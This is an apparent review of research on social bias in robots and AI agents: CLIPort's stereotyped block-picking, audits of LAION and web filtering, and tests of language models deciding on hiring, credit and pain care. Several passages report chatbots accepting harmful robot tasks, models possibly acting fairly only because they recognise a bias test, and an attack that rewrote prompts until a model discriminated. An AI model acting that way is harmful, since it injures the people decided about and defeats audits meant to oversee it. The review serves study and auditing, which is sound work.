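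In 2022, Hundt and colleagues knew of no method that would let such a robot refuse. Some models can now refuse, and *VisBias* (2025) notes that safety-trained vision-language models may refuse direct questions about people. Refusing may be harder for robot policies. "Pack the criminal block" is a normal sentence about something the scene does not contain, and the GR00T model that Jang and colleagues had trained to ignore nonsense still acted when given instructions of that kind.

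### One robot in a simulator

The experiment tested one controller, CLIPort, and never used a physical arm. Hundt and colleagues argue that safety engineers do not need a real crash to reject an aircraft that fails in simulation. They say developers should assume a system is unsafe once it fails an early check, and fix it before going further. They also considered a physical test unethical, and OpenAI's terms for CLIP at the time prohibited any deployed use. They chose CLIPort because its code and trained model were public, and they present it as one of several robot systems built on CLIP.

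This is a good argument for keeping CLIPort away from tasks that involve people. It is less convincing support for the broader conclusion about robots that use large pretrained models. Other controllers use CLIP differently, for instance to navigate to household objects, and a different design could weaken or strengthen CLIP's associations. Even CLIPort's real-world tests used a separate model, trained on 179 examples from a physical arm.

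The experiment is still important because it measured actions. Agarwal and colleagues had shown that CLIP attaches harmful labels to faces, but those associations might not have affected what a robot picked up. CLIPort's choices varied with the face on the block, and for at least one pair of job words the differences matched a stereotype.

### Pausing the work or repairing the model

Hundt and colleagues recommend that developers pause, rework or even wind down robot-learning methods that physically act out stereotypes, until they can prove the outcomes "safe, effective, and just". In a release that Technology Networks published as *Widely Used AI Model Makes Robots Racist and Sexist*, William Agnew, one of the lead authors, argued that people should assume any such system is unsafe for marginalised groups until its developers prove otherwise.

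"Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes" mainly argues that correcting measured disparities will never be enough. CLIP accepts any picture and any text, so developers can fix every fault they have found and still leave countless others untested. According to the paper, even a robot that passed the paper's own test would not be ready for use. The paper recommends limiting each robot to a range of inputs small enough to audit in full. It also calls for robotics conferences to adopt ethics reviews, noting that none of the public reviews from the 2021 conference where CLIPort appeared raised the issue of stereotypes in CLIP.

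The argument for repair is that specific changes can often reduce specific faults. In real-world tests, Shridhar and colleagues found that CLIPort struggled to put yellow blocks in anything but a blue bowl, because its only example with yellow blocks used a blue bowl. One or two examples of a coloured block going into different bowls were enough to make it follow the command. Shridhar and colleagues also acknowledge that CLIP may carry harmful biases, and suggest keeping people involved during training and use. Agarwal and colleagues found that adding "child" as an option cut the share of 10- to 19-year-olds who received a crime-related or non-human label from 29.5% to 14.7%.

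These repairs worked because someone had spotted the problem. A developer can add a missing label to a fixed list, but the user of a language-controlled robot can type anything. More recordings of blocks and bowls would not change the frozen copy of CLIP, although the layers above it might learn to rely on it less. Researchers have since tried to reduce bias in vision-language models themselves, as in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025), but *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) finds that such models still systematically encode stereotypes about age, gender and race.

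Hundt and colleagues propose reworking a system as one option, so the two positions differ mainly on whether its use should continue during that work. The evidence supports a pause where a robot would choose between people or pictures of people. It gives much less reason to stop a similar robot from sorting screws, provided that its developers can keep it to that job.

### No repeat found on newer robot policies

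A brief search found no repeat of this experiment on a VLA from 2025 or 2026. Recent work has mostly tested the underlying models. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, measured bias by gender, race, age and skin tone in five vision-language models. The least biased scored 98 on a scale where 0 would mean no bias. They also found that measuring bias properly requires asking each question in several ways. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) covers robots directed by language models, which decide in words what the robots should do.

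Neither kind of test can replace repeating the experiment on a VLA. Unlike CLIPort, which chooses the highest-scoring pixel, a VLA outputs continuous movements, and its robot training may alter the underlying vision-language model. These differences could weaken or strengthen the stereotypes. A new experiment could repeat the two-block design with many more faces and compare the VLA with a policy that had no web pretraining, to show how much of any disparity came from the web.

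## Tracing social bias back to web image datasets

CLIP probably caused at least part of the robot arm's unequal treatment of faces. Nobody outside OpenAI can check where CLIP learned this bias, because the company never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used for training, so researchers study open substitutes. The German non-profit LAION gathered pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and published LAION-400M and later the much larger LAION-5B. Each entry links to an image and includes its alt-text, the description a website supplies for people who cannot see the picture. The OpenCLIP project hosts CLIP-style models trained on these collections, so researchers can compare the models with their training data.

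### The first audits of LAION

A 2021 audit by Abeba Birhane and others found pornography and malign stereotypes in LAION-400M. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues tested whether the problem worsened as the dataset grew. They ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. It flagged 0.298% of the first sample and 0.344% of the second. They suspect that the larger collection drew on worse parts of the web, and note that LAION had also relaxed its test of whether a caption matches its picture.

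The increase is about five captions in every 10,000, but the larger dataset would still contain roughly eight million flagged captions. Both figures depend on the detector, which rated a political complaint about immigrants and taxes as 90% likely to be hateful. LAION's safety filter checked only the images, so it missed violent or hateful captions attached to harmless pictures.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) recounts how, in 2023, the researcher David Thiel used digital fingerprints and other techniques to identify thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. These images were a grave harm whether or not any model learned from them. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in 2024.

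The people pictured in the cleaned version are still demographically skewed. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million of its links, retrieved 464,161 images and analysed 79,902 faces. White people made up 50% to 60% of the faces, and men were linked with angry expressions and women with happy ones. The estimated share of men was 57% to 61% with one classifier and above 70% with another. The reported margin of error, about half a percentage point, covers only sampling error, and errors in the automatic labels are a larger source of uncertainty.

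### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Most earlier audits examined only a sample of the images or only the captions. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled the people in every image they could recover, about 91% of the original dataset. An object detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

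To label perceived gender, the team used three vision-language models to classify 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. They selected 100,000, mostly ones that all three models had labelled the same way, and used them to train a smaller classifier that could process the whole dataset. For perceived race and ethnicity, they searched for captions containing country names and related terms, then labelled 7 million of the images with the same three models. They used the cases where all three labels matched to train a second classifier, which had seven groups and an "unclear" option.

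Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. The team compared the labels using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. For race and ethnicity, the two people had a kappa of 0.654. With eight equally common labels, that would mean agreeing on about 70% of images. The classifier's average kappa with the people was 0.638, so it matched them almost as well as they matched each other.

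Many of the labels are open to dispute, even though the classifier performs about as well as one could ask. Its 87.4% accuracy on its own test set overstates its reliability, because that set contained only images on which three models had already agreed. The labels also describe how people look to others, which may differ from how they identify.

Men appeared in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. About 28% of the boxes showed people labelled White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half had no clear racial label.

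### Who appears with crime-related words

Girrbach and colleagues next collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. For each group $g$, they compared its share of these images with its usual share:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{P(g \mid \text{crime word})}{P(g)} - 1.$$

| Perceived group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
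| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A 206% increase roughly triples a group's share, so a group that normally appeared in 2% of images would appear in about 6% of those with crime-related captions.

These figures do not measure how often people commit crimes, or even how often the people pictured were accused of them. The word list includes "corruption", "prosecution" and "arrest", which could describe a picture of a lawyer or a police officer, and "battery", which could describe a picture of a phone. CLIP can still learn a bias from such captions, because it learns to match a whole caption to a whole image and so can associate a word with people the word does not describe.

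The group with the largest increase is also hard to label. The human annotators often disagreed about who looked Middle Eastern, White or Latino. Random labelling errors would tend to hide a real difference between groups. But if the classifier partly relied on clothing common in news photographs of conflict, its labels could exaggerate the link with crime.

Girrbach and colleagues say the counts confirm what Agarwal and colleagues found in OpenAI's CLIP. The evidence on race is more mixed, because CLIP gave crime-related labels to white faces more often than to Black ones. OpenAI also trained CLIP on a different dataset, so LAION's captions cannot directly explain its behaviour.

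### Predicting gender bias from counts

To connect the dataset with models, the team examined words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the captioned images that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women. They used only words that appeared at least 100 times, which left 2,261 words from their main list.

To score CLIP's gender bias for a word, they took the word's average similarity to pictures of women, $\bar s_{\text{women}}$, and subtracted its average similarity to pictures of men, $\bar s_{\text{men}}$. They then divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the word's similarities across all the pictures:

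$$\text{bias} = \frac{\bar s_{\text{women}} - \bar s_{\text{men}}}{\sigma}.$$

A positive score means CLIP places the word closer to women. The team also tested Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They generated pictures of each role and counted how many of the people looked like women.

They then fitted a straight line to predict a model's bias from the counts. The invented figures below illustrate this for an image generator.

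| Word | Women in the dataset | Women in generated images | Prediction from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chef | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Manager | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Teacher | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Nurse | 90% | 70% | 70% |

The best line starts at 2.5% and rises by 0.75 points for every extra point in the dataset. The generated percentages vary around their average of 40%, and their squared distances from it add up to 3,600. Their squared distances from the line add up to 1,350. The line therefore accounts for

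$$R^2 = 1-\frac{1350}{3600}=0.625,$$

or 62.5% of the variation between words.

The actual $R^2$ values were 0.57 to 0.71 for CLIP, depending on the test photographs, and 0.63 and 0.64 for two versions of Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as predicting 60% to 70% of gender bias. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line improved the result by only one to three points.

The 60% to 70% figure measures how well the counts explain why some words lean further towards women or men than others. Correcting the counts would not necessarily remove that share of the bias.

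The figure also leaves out any bias that affects every word equally. If the generator in the example drew 10 percentage points fewer women for every role, the line would move down but $R^2$ would remain 0.625. The real models show signs of a general tilt towards men. Roles that were balanced in the dataset tended to lean male in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion drew mainly men for many roles that were mostly female in the dataset.

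### Why the fit does not prove cause

A model that starts from random weights must get its associations from training somehow, so it would be surprising if the data had no effect. But a match between a model's biases and its training data does not show which part of the data is responsible, or how much the bias would fall if developers changed the data.

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, yet the counts come from LAION-400M. These counts still predict the model's bias because the two datasets are similar, and both presumably reflect the same habits of photographing and describing people. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, also examined Stable Diffusion models that use CLIP to process their text, so bias can enter through CLIP as well.

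A model can also pick up a word's associations from related words. If a developer balanced the pictures captioned "nurse" by gender, but not those captioned "midwife" or "maternity ward", the model might still associate nurses with women because these words appear in similar captions. Girrbach and colleagues did not model such indirect links.

Even the counts may partly reflect an earlier model's bias. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to select pairs whose captions matched their pictures. If CLIP scored pictures of women as better matches for "nurse" than pictures of men, the selection would have removed a larger share of the pictures of male nurses.

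The team did not run a direct test, which would involve training the same model twice and changing the proportion of women for some randomly chosen words in the second dataset. If the model's bias changed for those words but not for the others, the proportion of women would be a cause of the bias.

The fit is also weakest for the associations most relevant to the robot-arm experiment. Of 59 crime-related words, all but "felony" leaned male in both the dataset and CLIP, but the counts poorly predicted which words leaned furthest. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with non-white people.

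### What more data and larger models change

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested whether a larger dataset would dilute unwanted associations. They compared models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on the larger LAION-2B-en, using the 597 face photographs from the robot-arm experiment. For each photograph, the models had to choose among "human being", four non-human labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often each model chose "criminal".

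| Model | Black men, smaller → larger dataset | White men, smaller → larger dataset | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89% → 49% | 63% → 27% | 26 → 23 |
| ViT-B-32 | 99% → 80% | 89% → 33% | 10 → 46 |
| ViT-L-14 | 12% → 77% | 8% → 61% | 4 → 16 |

ViT-L-14, the largest of the three, labelled far more people as criminals after training on the larger dataset. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) had reported a rise from 21.2% to 41.3% for Black women, which matches this model's results. The two smaller models used the label less often, but in ViT-B-32 the rate fell so much faster for white men that the racial gap more than quadrupled. Judged only by its overall rate, ViT-B-32 would seem to have improved.

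These figures come from an artificial test with one neutral label and seven offensive ones. Few websites caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so that label may have matched every face poorly. Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could reverse the results, and that training details may also have affected them. The experiment shows that a larger dataset can make a stereotype worse, but not that it usually will.

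Reliance on misleading backgrounds follows a different pattern. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models. In one test, models had to identify whether celebrities had blond hair, with gender as a misleading cue. In another, they had to identify whether a car was a city or country type after the researchers had pasted it onto a city or country background beside an object such as a traffic light or cow. The researchers scored each model on the combination it handled worst, then calculated the correlation between this score and model size. A correlation of 1 would mean that larger models always ranked higher, and 0 would mean no relationship.

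| What was larger | Ordinary image recognition | Hair colour, worst group | Cars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| The training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

When only model size changed, the larger model did better at ordinary recognition in 25 of 26 comparisons. On the car test, it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. The average fell by 4.2 percentage points, but the nearly even split suggests that the effect is more unpredictable than consistently harmful. Larger models tended to do better when the background and object matched the car. This advantage mostly disappeared when both were misleading, which suggests that the larger models were partly better at using context.

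More data may therefore weaken accidental links while strengthening social ones. The web has plenty of pictures of pickup trucks in cities, and a larger sample contains more of these exceptions. A stereotype repeated across millions of captions, however, may become easier to learn. Wolfe and colleagues provide some support for this explanation, finding that dataset size predicts how closely CLIP's biased impressions of faces resemble people's. But in a study of 131 CLIP models, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of dataset mattered most and that dataset size had no significant effect on social and other associations.

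### Filters that remove some people more than others

Developers usually filter web data automatically, and the filter can introduce its own bias. DataComp, a project for comparing ways of building datasets, starts with a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its standard CLIP filter scores how well each caption matches its image and keeps the top 30%. LAION used the same method with fixed score cut-offs of 0.30 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en.

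Hong and colleagues compared the DataComp pool before and after filtering. The filter discarded data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates than average. It was also more likely to keep data about Western countries than non-Western ones. Some of the groups whose data it removed more often were already underrepresented, a pattern the researchers call exclusion amplification.

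A group's share after filtering is

$$\text{new share}=\text{old share}\times\frac{\text{group's keep rate}}{\text{overall keep rate}}.$$

If a group makes up 5% of the pool and the filter keeps 20% of its pairs, compared with 30% of all pairs, the group's share falls to 3.3%. Discarding 80% of the group's data, rather than the overall 70%, therefore cuts its representation by a third.

A low CLIP score may reflect a poor caption, or one in a language that CLIP handles badly because OpenAI trained it mainly on English text, so it does not prove that CLIP is prejudiced against the people in the picture. Whatever the cause, removing low-scoring images reduces their group's representation in the dataset. Meanwhile, large quantities of images from sexually explicit websites passed both the CLIP filter and an earlier filter meant to remove such material.

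Developers typically choose these filters because the resulting models do well on standard recognition tests. Ghate and colleagues found that datasets filtered this way tended to produce models with stronger biases. The largest increase came from data selected by DFN, a network trained to find high-quality pairs. But part of that increase may be harmless, because their calculation combined social associations with others, such as linking flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness.

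Filtering can also help. Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group in the car test, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. They attribute the whole difference to curation, but the averages also cover different model designs. Filtering did not raise the car score in another of their comparisons, where models trained on DataComp's filtered billion-pair dataset and on an unfiltered one of the same size both averaged 62.0%. The models trained on the filtered data did much better on hair colour, however.

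A developer who filters data to improve recognition may therefore make a robot rely less on backgrounds but strengthen its social associations. The developer would have to test for both faults to detect this trade-off.

### The missing test on robots

These experiments measure datasets or the models trained on them, and none includes a robot. They make it more plausible that the robot arm's stereotypes came from web data, but they cannot show how much of a model's bias remains after robot training and affects the robot's behaviour.

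Outsiders cannot repeat the counts for many newer robots. OpenVLA and π0 process images with the SigLIP network, which Google trained on WebLI, its unreleased collection of 10 billion image-text pairs.

Researchers could test this with the open models by building two versions of a controller like CLIPort, one using the ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-400M and the other using the one trained on LAION-2B-en, and training both on the same robot demonstrations. The LAION-2B-en model chose "criminal" for Black men's faces about six times as often as the LAION-400M model. If the robot built on the LAION-2B-en model also picked up those faces more often when asked for "the criminal block", the experiment would connect a change in web data to a change in a robot's actions. Until someone runs it, a sensible default for robots is to follow *DataComp* (2023), which does not condone using its models for "any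 decisions involving people".

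## Language-model agents that make decisions about people

Many software agents use a language model to make decisions about people from text alone, such as a job application or a patient's notes. The text used for pretraining contains prejudice, just as web images do. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and avoid bigoted answers. A model that avoids such answers may still make unfair decisions, so researchers have begun to test its decisions directly.

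### Robots that know something about a person

An early test, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, used two models that are now long out of date, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. No robot moved. The researchers wrote each robot decision as an unfinished sentence with a fixed set of endings. One prompt introduced a rescue robot that gives people low, medium or high priority, then broke off after "The rescue priority of a blind person is". With $i$ for the prompt and $l$ for a possible ending, the robot's choice is the likeliest ending:

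$$l^* = \arg\max_{l}\; p(l \mid i).$$

The prompts were repeated with dozens of descriptions of people, covering gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. In nine tasks the robot assessed or reacted to one person, for instance by choosing a facial expression or a level of trust, and in seven it chose between two people.

GPT-3.5 gave harmless answers about most people but gave harmful answers with high confidence for a few labels. It chose low trust for people described as blind, mute or paralysed, and gave a probability of at least 80% that a person with ADHD would have a dirty room. It also predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" person but not for a "Romani" one, although the words refer to the same group. Mistral gave a probability of at least 70% that Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people were a high security risk, and chose disgust as the robot's expression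 on seeing a Jewish or Muslim person.

Some of the differences were reasonable, such as GPT-3.5's strong preference for helping disabled hotel guests with their luggage. But the model also favoured asking nondisabled over disabled people to cook dinner, by 67 percentage points on average. This held for almost every disability, including ones that do not affect cooking. For laundry, it favoured asking women over men by 42 points.

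The prompts always stated the trait and never allowed an answer such as "it makes no difference". The results therefore show what could happen if a developer let a robot use such information, but not how often it would happen. Mistral's results are weak evidence about fairness training because the version tested had only been pretrained. GPT-3.5's results are more relevant because OpenAI had post-trained that model.

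### Whether chatbots accept harmful instructions

Separately from discrimination, the paper tested whether chatbots would accept harmful tasks. In December 2023, the researchers asked four chatbots to rate tasks for a robot, including 31 harmful ones. HuggingChat, which ran Llama 2, marked 10 of the harmful tasks as acceptable, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 3 and Copilot 1. All four accepted taking a mobility aid away from its user.

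Chatbots accepted crimes more readily when the prompt described the steps instead of naming the crime. Every chatbot rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. The paper also counts rating a harmful task as feasible as a safety failure. That criterion is weaker, since a chatbot can correctly say that theft is possible without agreeing to steal.

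A chatbot that treated every group alike could fail this test, and one that refused every crime could still distrust blind people.

### What a model says and what its agents do

*Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) compares a model's answers about social groups with its decisions when it plays a member of such a group. One scenario involves a flood.

The researchers first asked a model to invent a person of a given gender and describe how likely that person would be to evacuate in an emergency. One persona was Clara, a 42-year-old woman with two children at home. They then told the same model that it was Clara, at home with a task to finish. A message from the local emergency office warned of flooding within 24 hours and advised residents to be ready to leave. Leaving would interrupt the task, but staying might be dangerous. The model had to answer "Evacuate" or "Stay".

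They ran this with 100 invented people for each of three genders. If $r_g$ is the share of group $g$ that evacuated, the enacted bias is

$$\text{gap} = \max_g r_g - \min_g r_g.$$

For example, evacuation rates of 90%, 70% and 60% would give a gap of 0.30. To measure stated bias, the researchers described the same flood, told the model that someone had evacuated, and asked for that person's most likely gender, with "unknown" among the options.

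They did the same for race and political ideology, and in three more scenarios: joining a protest despite a safety warning, sharing a critical article about a candidate, and choosing between careers as an astronaut and a plumber. That made twelve cases per model. The table gives the average gap and the number of cases with a statistically significant gap.

| Model | Stated bias | Enacted bias |
|---|---|---|
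| GPT-3 | 0.808 (12 of 12) | 0.069 (2 of 12) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.741 (9 of 12) | 0.549 (10 of 12) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.000 (0 of 12) | 0.513 (9 of 12) |
| GPT-4o | 0.083 (1 of 12) | 0.549 (11 of 12) |

GPT-4o's stated bias came from a single case, where it guessed all 500 times that a protester was liberal. Its enacted gaps were far larger than chance would produce. Of the 100 Asian personas, 99 obeyed the warning and stayed away from the protest, while every Black and Native American persona joined it. If all six racial groups had had a 50% probability of joining, chance would typically have produced a gap of about 0.13.

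Li and colleagues conclude that enacted bias grew as the models advanced. But almost all of that growth came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the later figures barely differ. They also observe that most GPT-3 agents acted alike whatever their persona. GPT-3's low bias score may therefore reflect poor role-playing rather than fairness.

### Playing a person and judging a person

An obvious objection is that these simulations measure role-play, since the model makes decisions as Clara rather than decisions about her, such as whether to give her a job or a loan.

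A further experiment by Li and colleagues supports the objection. They gave GPT-4o either just a name and a gender or race, or a persona written without the question about evacuating. In both versions, the gender and race gaps in the flood scenario were no longer significant. The model seems to have introduced the stereotype mainly when it wrote the persona, and the instructions for writing it came close to asking for the decision in advance.

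Some differences may also be accurate. Published studies find that women evacuate more often than men, and GPT-4o's behaviour matched the direction of all six real-world patterns that the researchers could check. A planner simulating a flood might want to keep such differences. But the model tended to act as if one trait described the whole person. Personas defined by their politics evacuated 38.6% of the time on average, compared with 73% for those defined by gender, although every real person has both traits.

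The test does measure role-play, as the objection says, but role-play can affect people when an agent acts on a user's behalf or stands in for the public in a simulation. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) found significant gaps of this kind in 506 everyday decision scenarios. Members of the public who reviewed the gaps often judged them against their own stereotypes, which is a weakness of crowdsourced audits.

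Personas can change how well an agent works. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026), demographic personas unrelated to the task lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy in a card game by up to 26.2%. Performance on database and operating-system tasks usually changed by only 2% to 5%. An agent might therefore serve a user worse if its prompt included the user's personal profile, though the experiment did not involve real users.

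### Changing the face and keeping the photograph

To test how a model treats different people, researchers have to ask it for decisions about people who differ only in the trait being studied. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. An image-editing model redrew each face to show every combination of five racial groups and two genders, producing 480 pictures. The clothes, pose, lighting and background stayed the same.

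The researchers showed models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of pictures made from the same photograph, and asked which person seemed to earn more, which seemed better educated and which the user would feel safer approaching. They asked each question twice, swapping the pictures' positions, and discarded the 19.2% of comparisons in which a model refused or changed its answer. Models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the safer people to approach. On income, they often favoured white men and rarely chose Black women.

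These preferences look extreme partly because the models had to pick someone. For income, Gemini chose the same group almost every time in 79% of the 45 possible pairings of groups. A very slight preference can produce that result if nothing else distinguishes the pictures, much as a tiny difference in score decided which block the CLIP robot arm picked up. Guessing who earns more, even accurately, is also a different task from deciding who should earn more.

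In another task, closer to a real decision, the models recommended a salary after reading a short biography and seeing a portrait. The recommended salary varied with the face even though every face was paired with the same biographies. Some models recommended much lower salaries for non-white chief executives than for white ones, but in other occupations the racial gaps were smaller or reversed.

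Results with the controlled photographs also suggest that earlier tests overstated the effect of faces. Chen and colleagues measured how far Gemini's answers about each group's salary differed from its answers overall. For Black people, the score was 19.4 with the ordinary photographs from the earlier VisBias test and 3.9 with the controlled, edited ones. The two sets differ in other ways too, but clothes and backgrounds probably explain some of the drop. When the question was about education, however, the score for Black people rose from 2.5 to 4.9.

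### Hiring, lending and medical care

For text, researchers usually change only the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of otherwise identical applications, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Across 24,024 pairs, that is a gap of

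$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = 2.12\%,$$

somewhat larger than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment had found among large American employers.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points, and most favoured women over men, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations, but only one model represents the older generation. They point out that favouring Black candidates is also unequal treatment.

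*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, consumer credit and emergency medicine. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error ruled out a gap much larger than half a point. The results were similar when the models submitted their decisions through software tools, as agents do.

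Models may behave well only because they recognise a test. When the four applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them equal every time and, if asked, described the exercise as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden racial preference. The researchers then disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality. Only 2% of the models' unprompted descriptions mentioned a fairness test, and there was still no significant racial gap. The advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial difference the researchers measured.

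Medical results are similar but less precise. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on written cases of patients in pain, with race and sex either stated or implied by a name. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Differences in rated pain did not exceed one point on a ten-point scale. Results for opioid decisions were less certain, and the first of the paper's two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

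The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. Models can also give different answers to the same question. Young and Matthews cite research in which repeated runs produced a different action 8.7% of the time, and 17.9% of the time for caution over controlled drugs. If 10% of answers change when an audit swaps a patient's race, this variation between runs may therefore explain the changes without any bias.

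These experiments are good evidence that large gaps by name are now uncommon in simple decisions. They are weaker evidence about traits that developers may not have addressed in training. Young and Matthews also describe an audit of emergency triage in which race had no harmful effect on a patient's priority, but a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use did.

### Equal decisions from a model that still encodes race

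A model can treat groups equally in its decisions and still keep the associations it learned in pretraining. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved both groups at equal rates, but the average difference between their hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, grew through most of the network.

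To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added it to the hidden state of individual applications:

$$\tilde h = h + d\,\alpha\,\mu,$$

where $h$ is the original state, $\mu$ is the average difference between Black and white names, $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At some layers this reversed nearly all decisions. It also worked much better in one direction than the other, and the favoured direction in Gemma was the opposite of that in another model, Qwen2.5.

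They used strengths from 5 to 40, which added many times the difference that a change of name normally makes. The experiment shows that information about race can change a decision if someone amplifies it, but it does not show that this happens in ordinary use.

Their other attacks are closer to practical risks. In one, a second language model rewrote the prompt until Gemma disadvantaged applicants with Black names, though the prompt never included an open request for bias. Adjusting fewer than 6,000 numbers in one layer also produced consistent bias. A bank that fine-tunes a fair model should therefore retest it afterwards.

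### Pretraining, post-training or the prompt

Pretraining text is unlikely to explain every biased decision a model makes. A bias towards Black and female candidates is hard to attribute to text from a society whose employers have tended to favour white candidates. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused it, but they did not compare models before and after post-training.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that, in hiring, post-training consistently increased bias against older applicants, while its effect on racial and gender bias varied from model to model. The finding about age matters in practice because a class action against the recruitment software company Workday alleges discrimination against older workers as well as Black and female applicants.

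Gender stereotypes learned in pretraining can persist after post-training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed the open model OLMo 3 through its training stages. Post-training made the model describe workers as women more often in every kind of job, but it still described workers as men most often in the same jobs as before. A developer who checked only the overall share of women could miss this stereotype.

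The training stages are also hard to separate. Developers often post-train a language model using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers. They usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Gemma and Llama favour different values, and that the difference persists through further training on human preferences. Some of the bias that appears in post-training may therefore come from another model's pretraining.

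Prompts are a third source of bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes research in which ChatGPT's assessments of candidates repeated the gendered language of the job advertisements it was given. An employer could introduce or remove this bias by rewording the advertisement, without changing the model.

### When several agents decide together

Some developers have several models discuss a decision before settling on an answer. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had 20 groups of three models predict either a person's income or a bank customer's credit risk. The models saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own for up to five rounds. The researchers measured bias mainly as the gap between men and women in how often the predictions were right or wrong.

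Discussion usually changed this gap very little. Measured as the difference in accuracy, the median change was a fall of 3% for income and 8% for credit risk. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit risk. In one group, the three models had accuracy gaps of 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115 on their own, and a gap of 0.133 or 0.136 together, depending on the discussion format. Another group did better than any of its members.

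Part of this unpredictability may be noise. The income test used 488 people, probably about a third of them women, so different answers about five women could move the gap by 3 percentage points. The largest increases, of up to about tenfold, are relative to a single model's gap, and a tiny gap can grow many times over and still be small. The researchers also did not test the same people with their gender swapped, so the gaps show unequal errors but not whether gender caused them.

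Madigan and colleagues recommend that banks test the group of agents as a whole rather than rely on tests of individual agents. Running the same groups several times, with only the applicant's gender changed, would show how much of the added bias is real.

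## Text and code that teach language-model agents to misbehave

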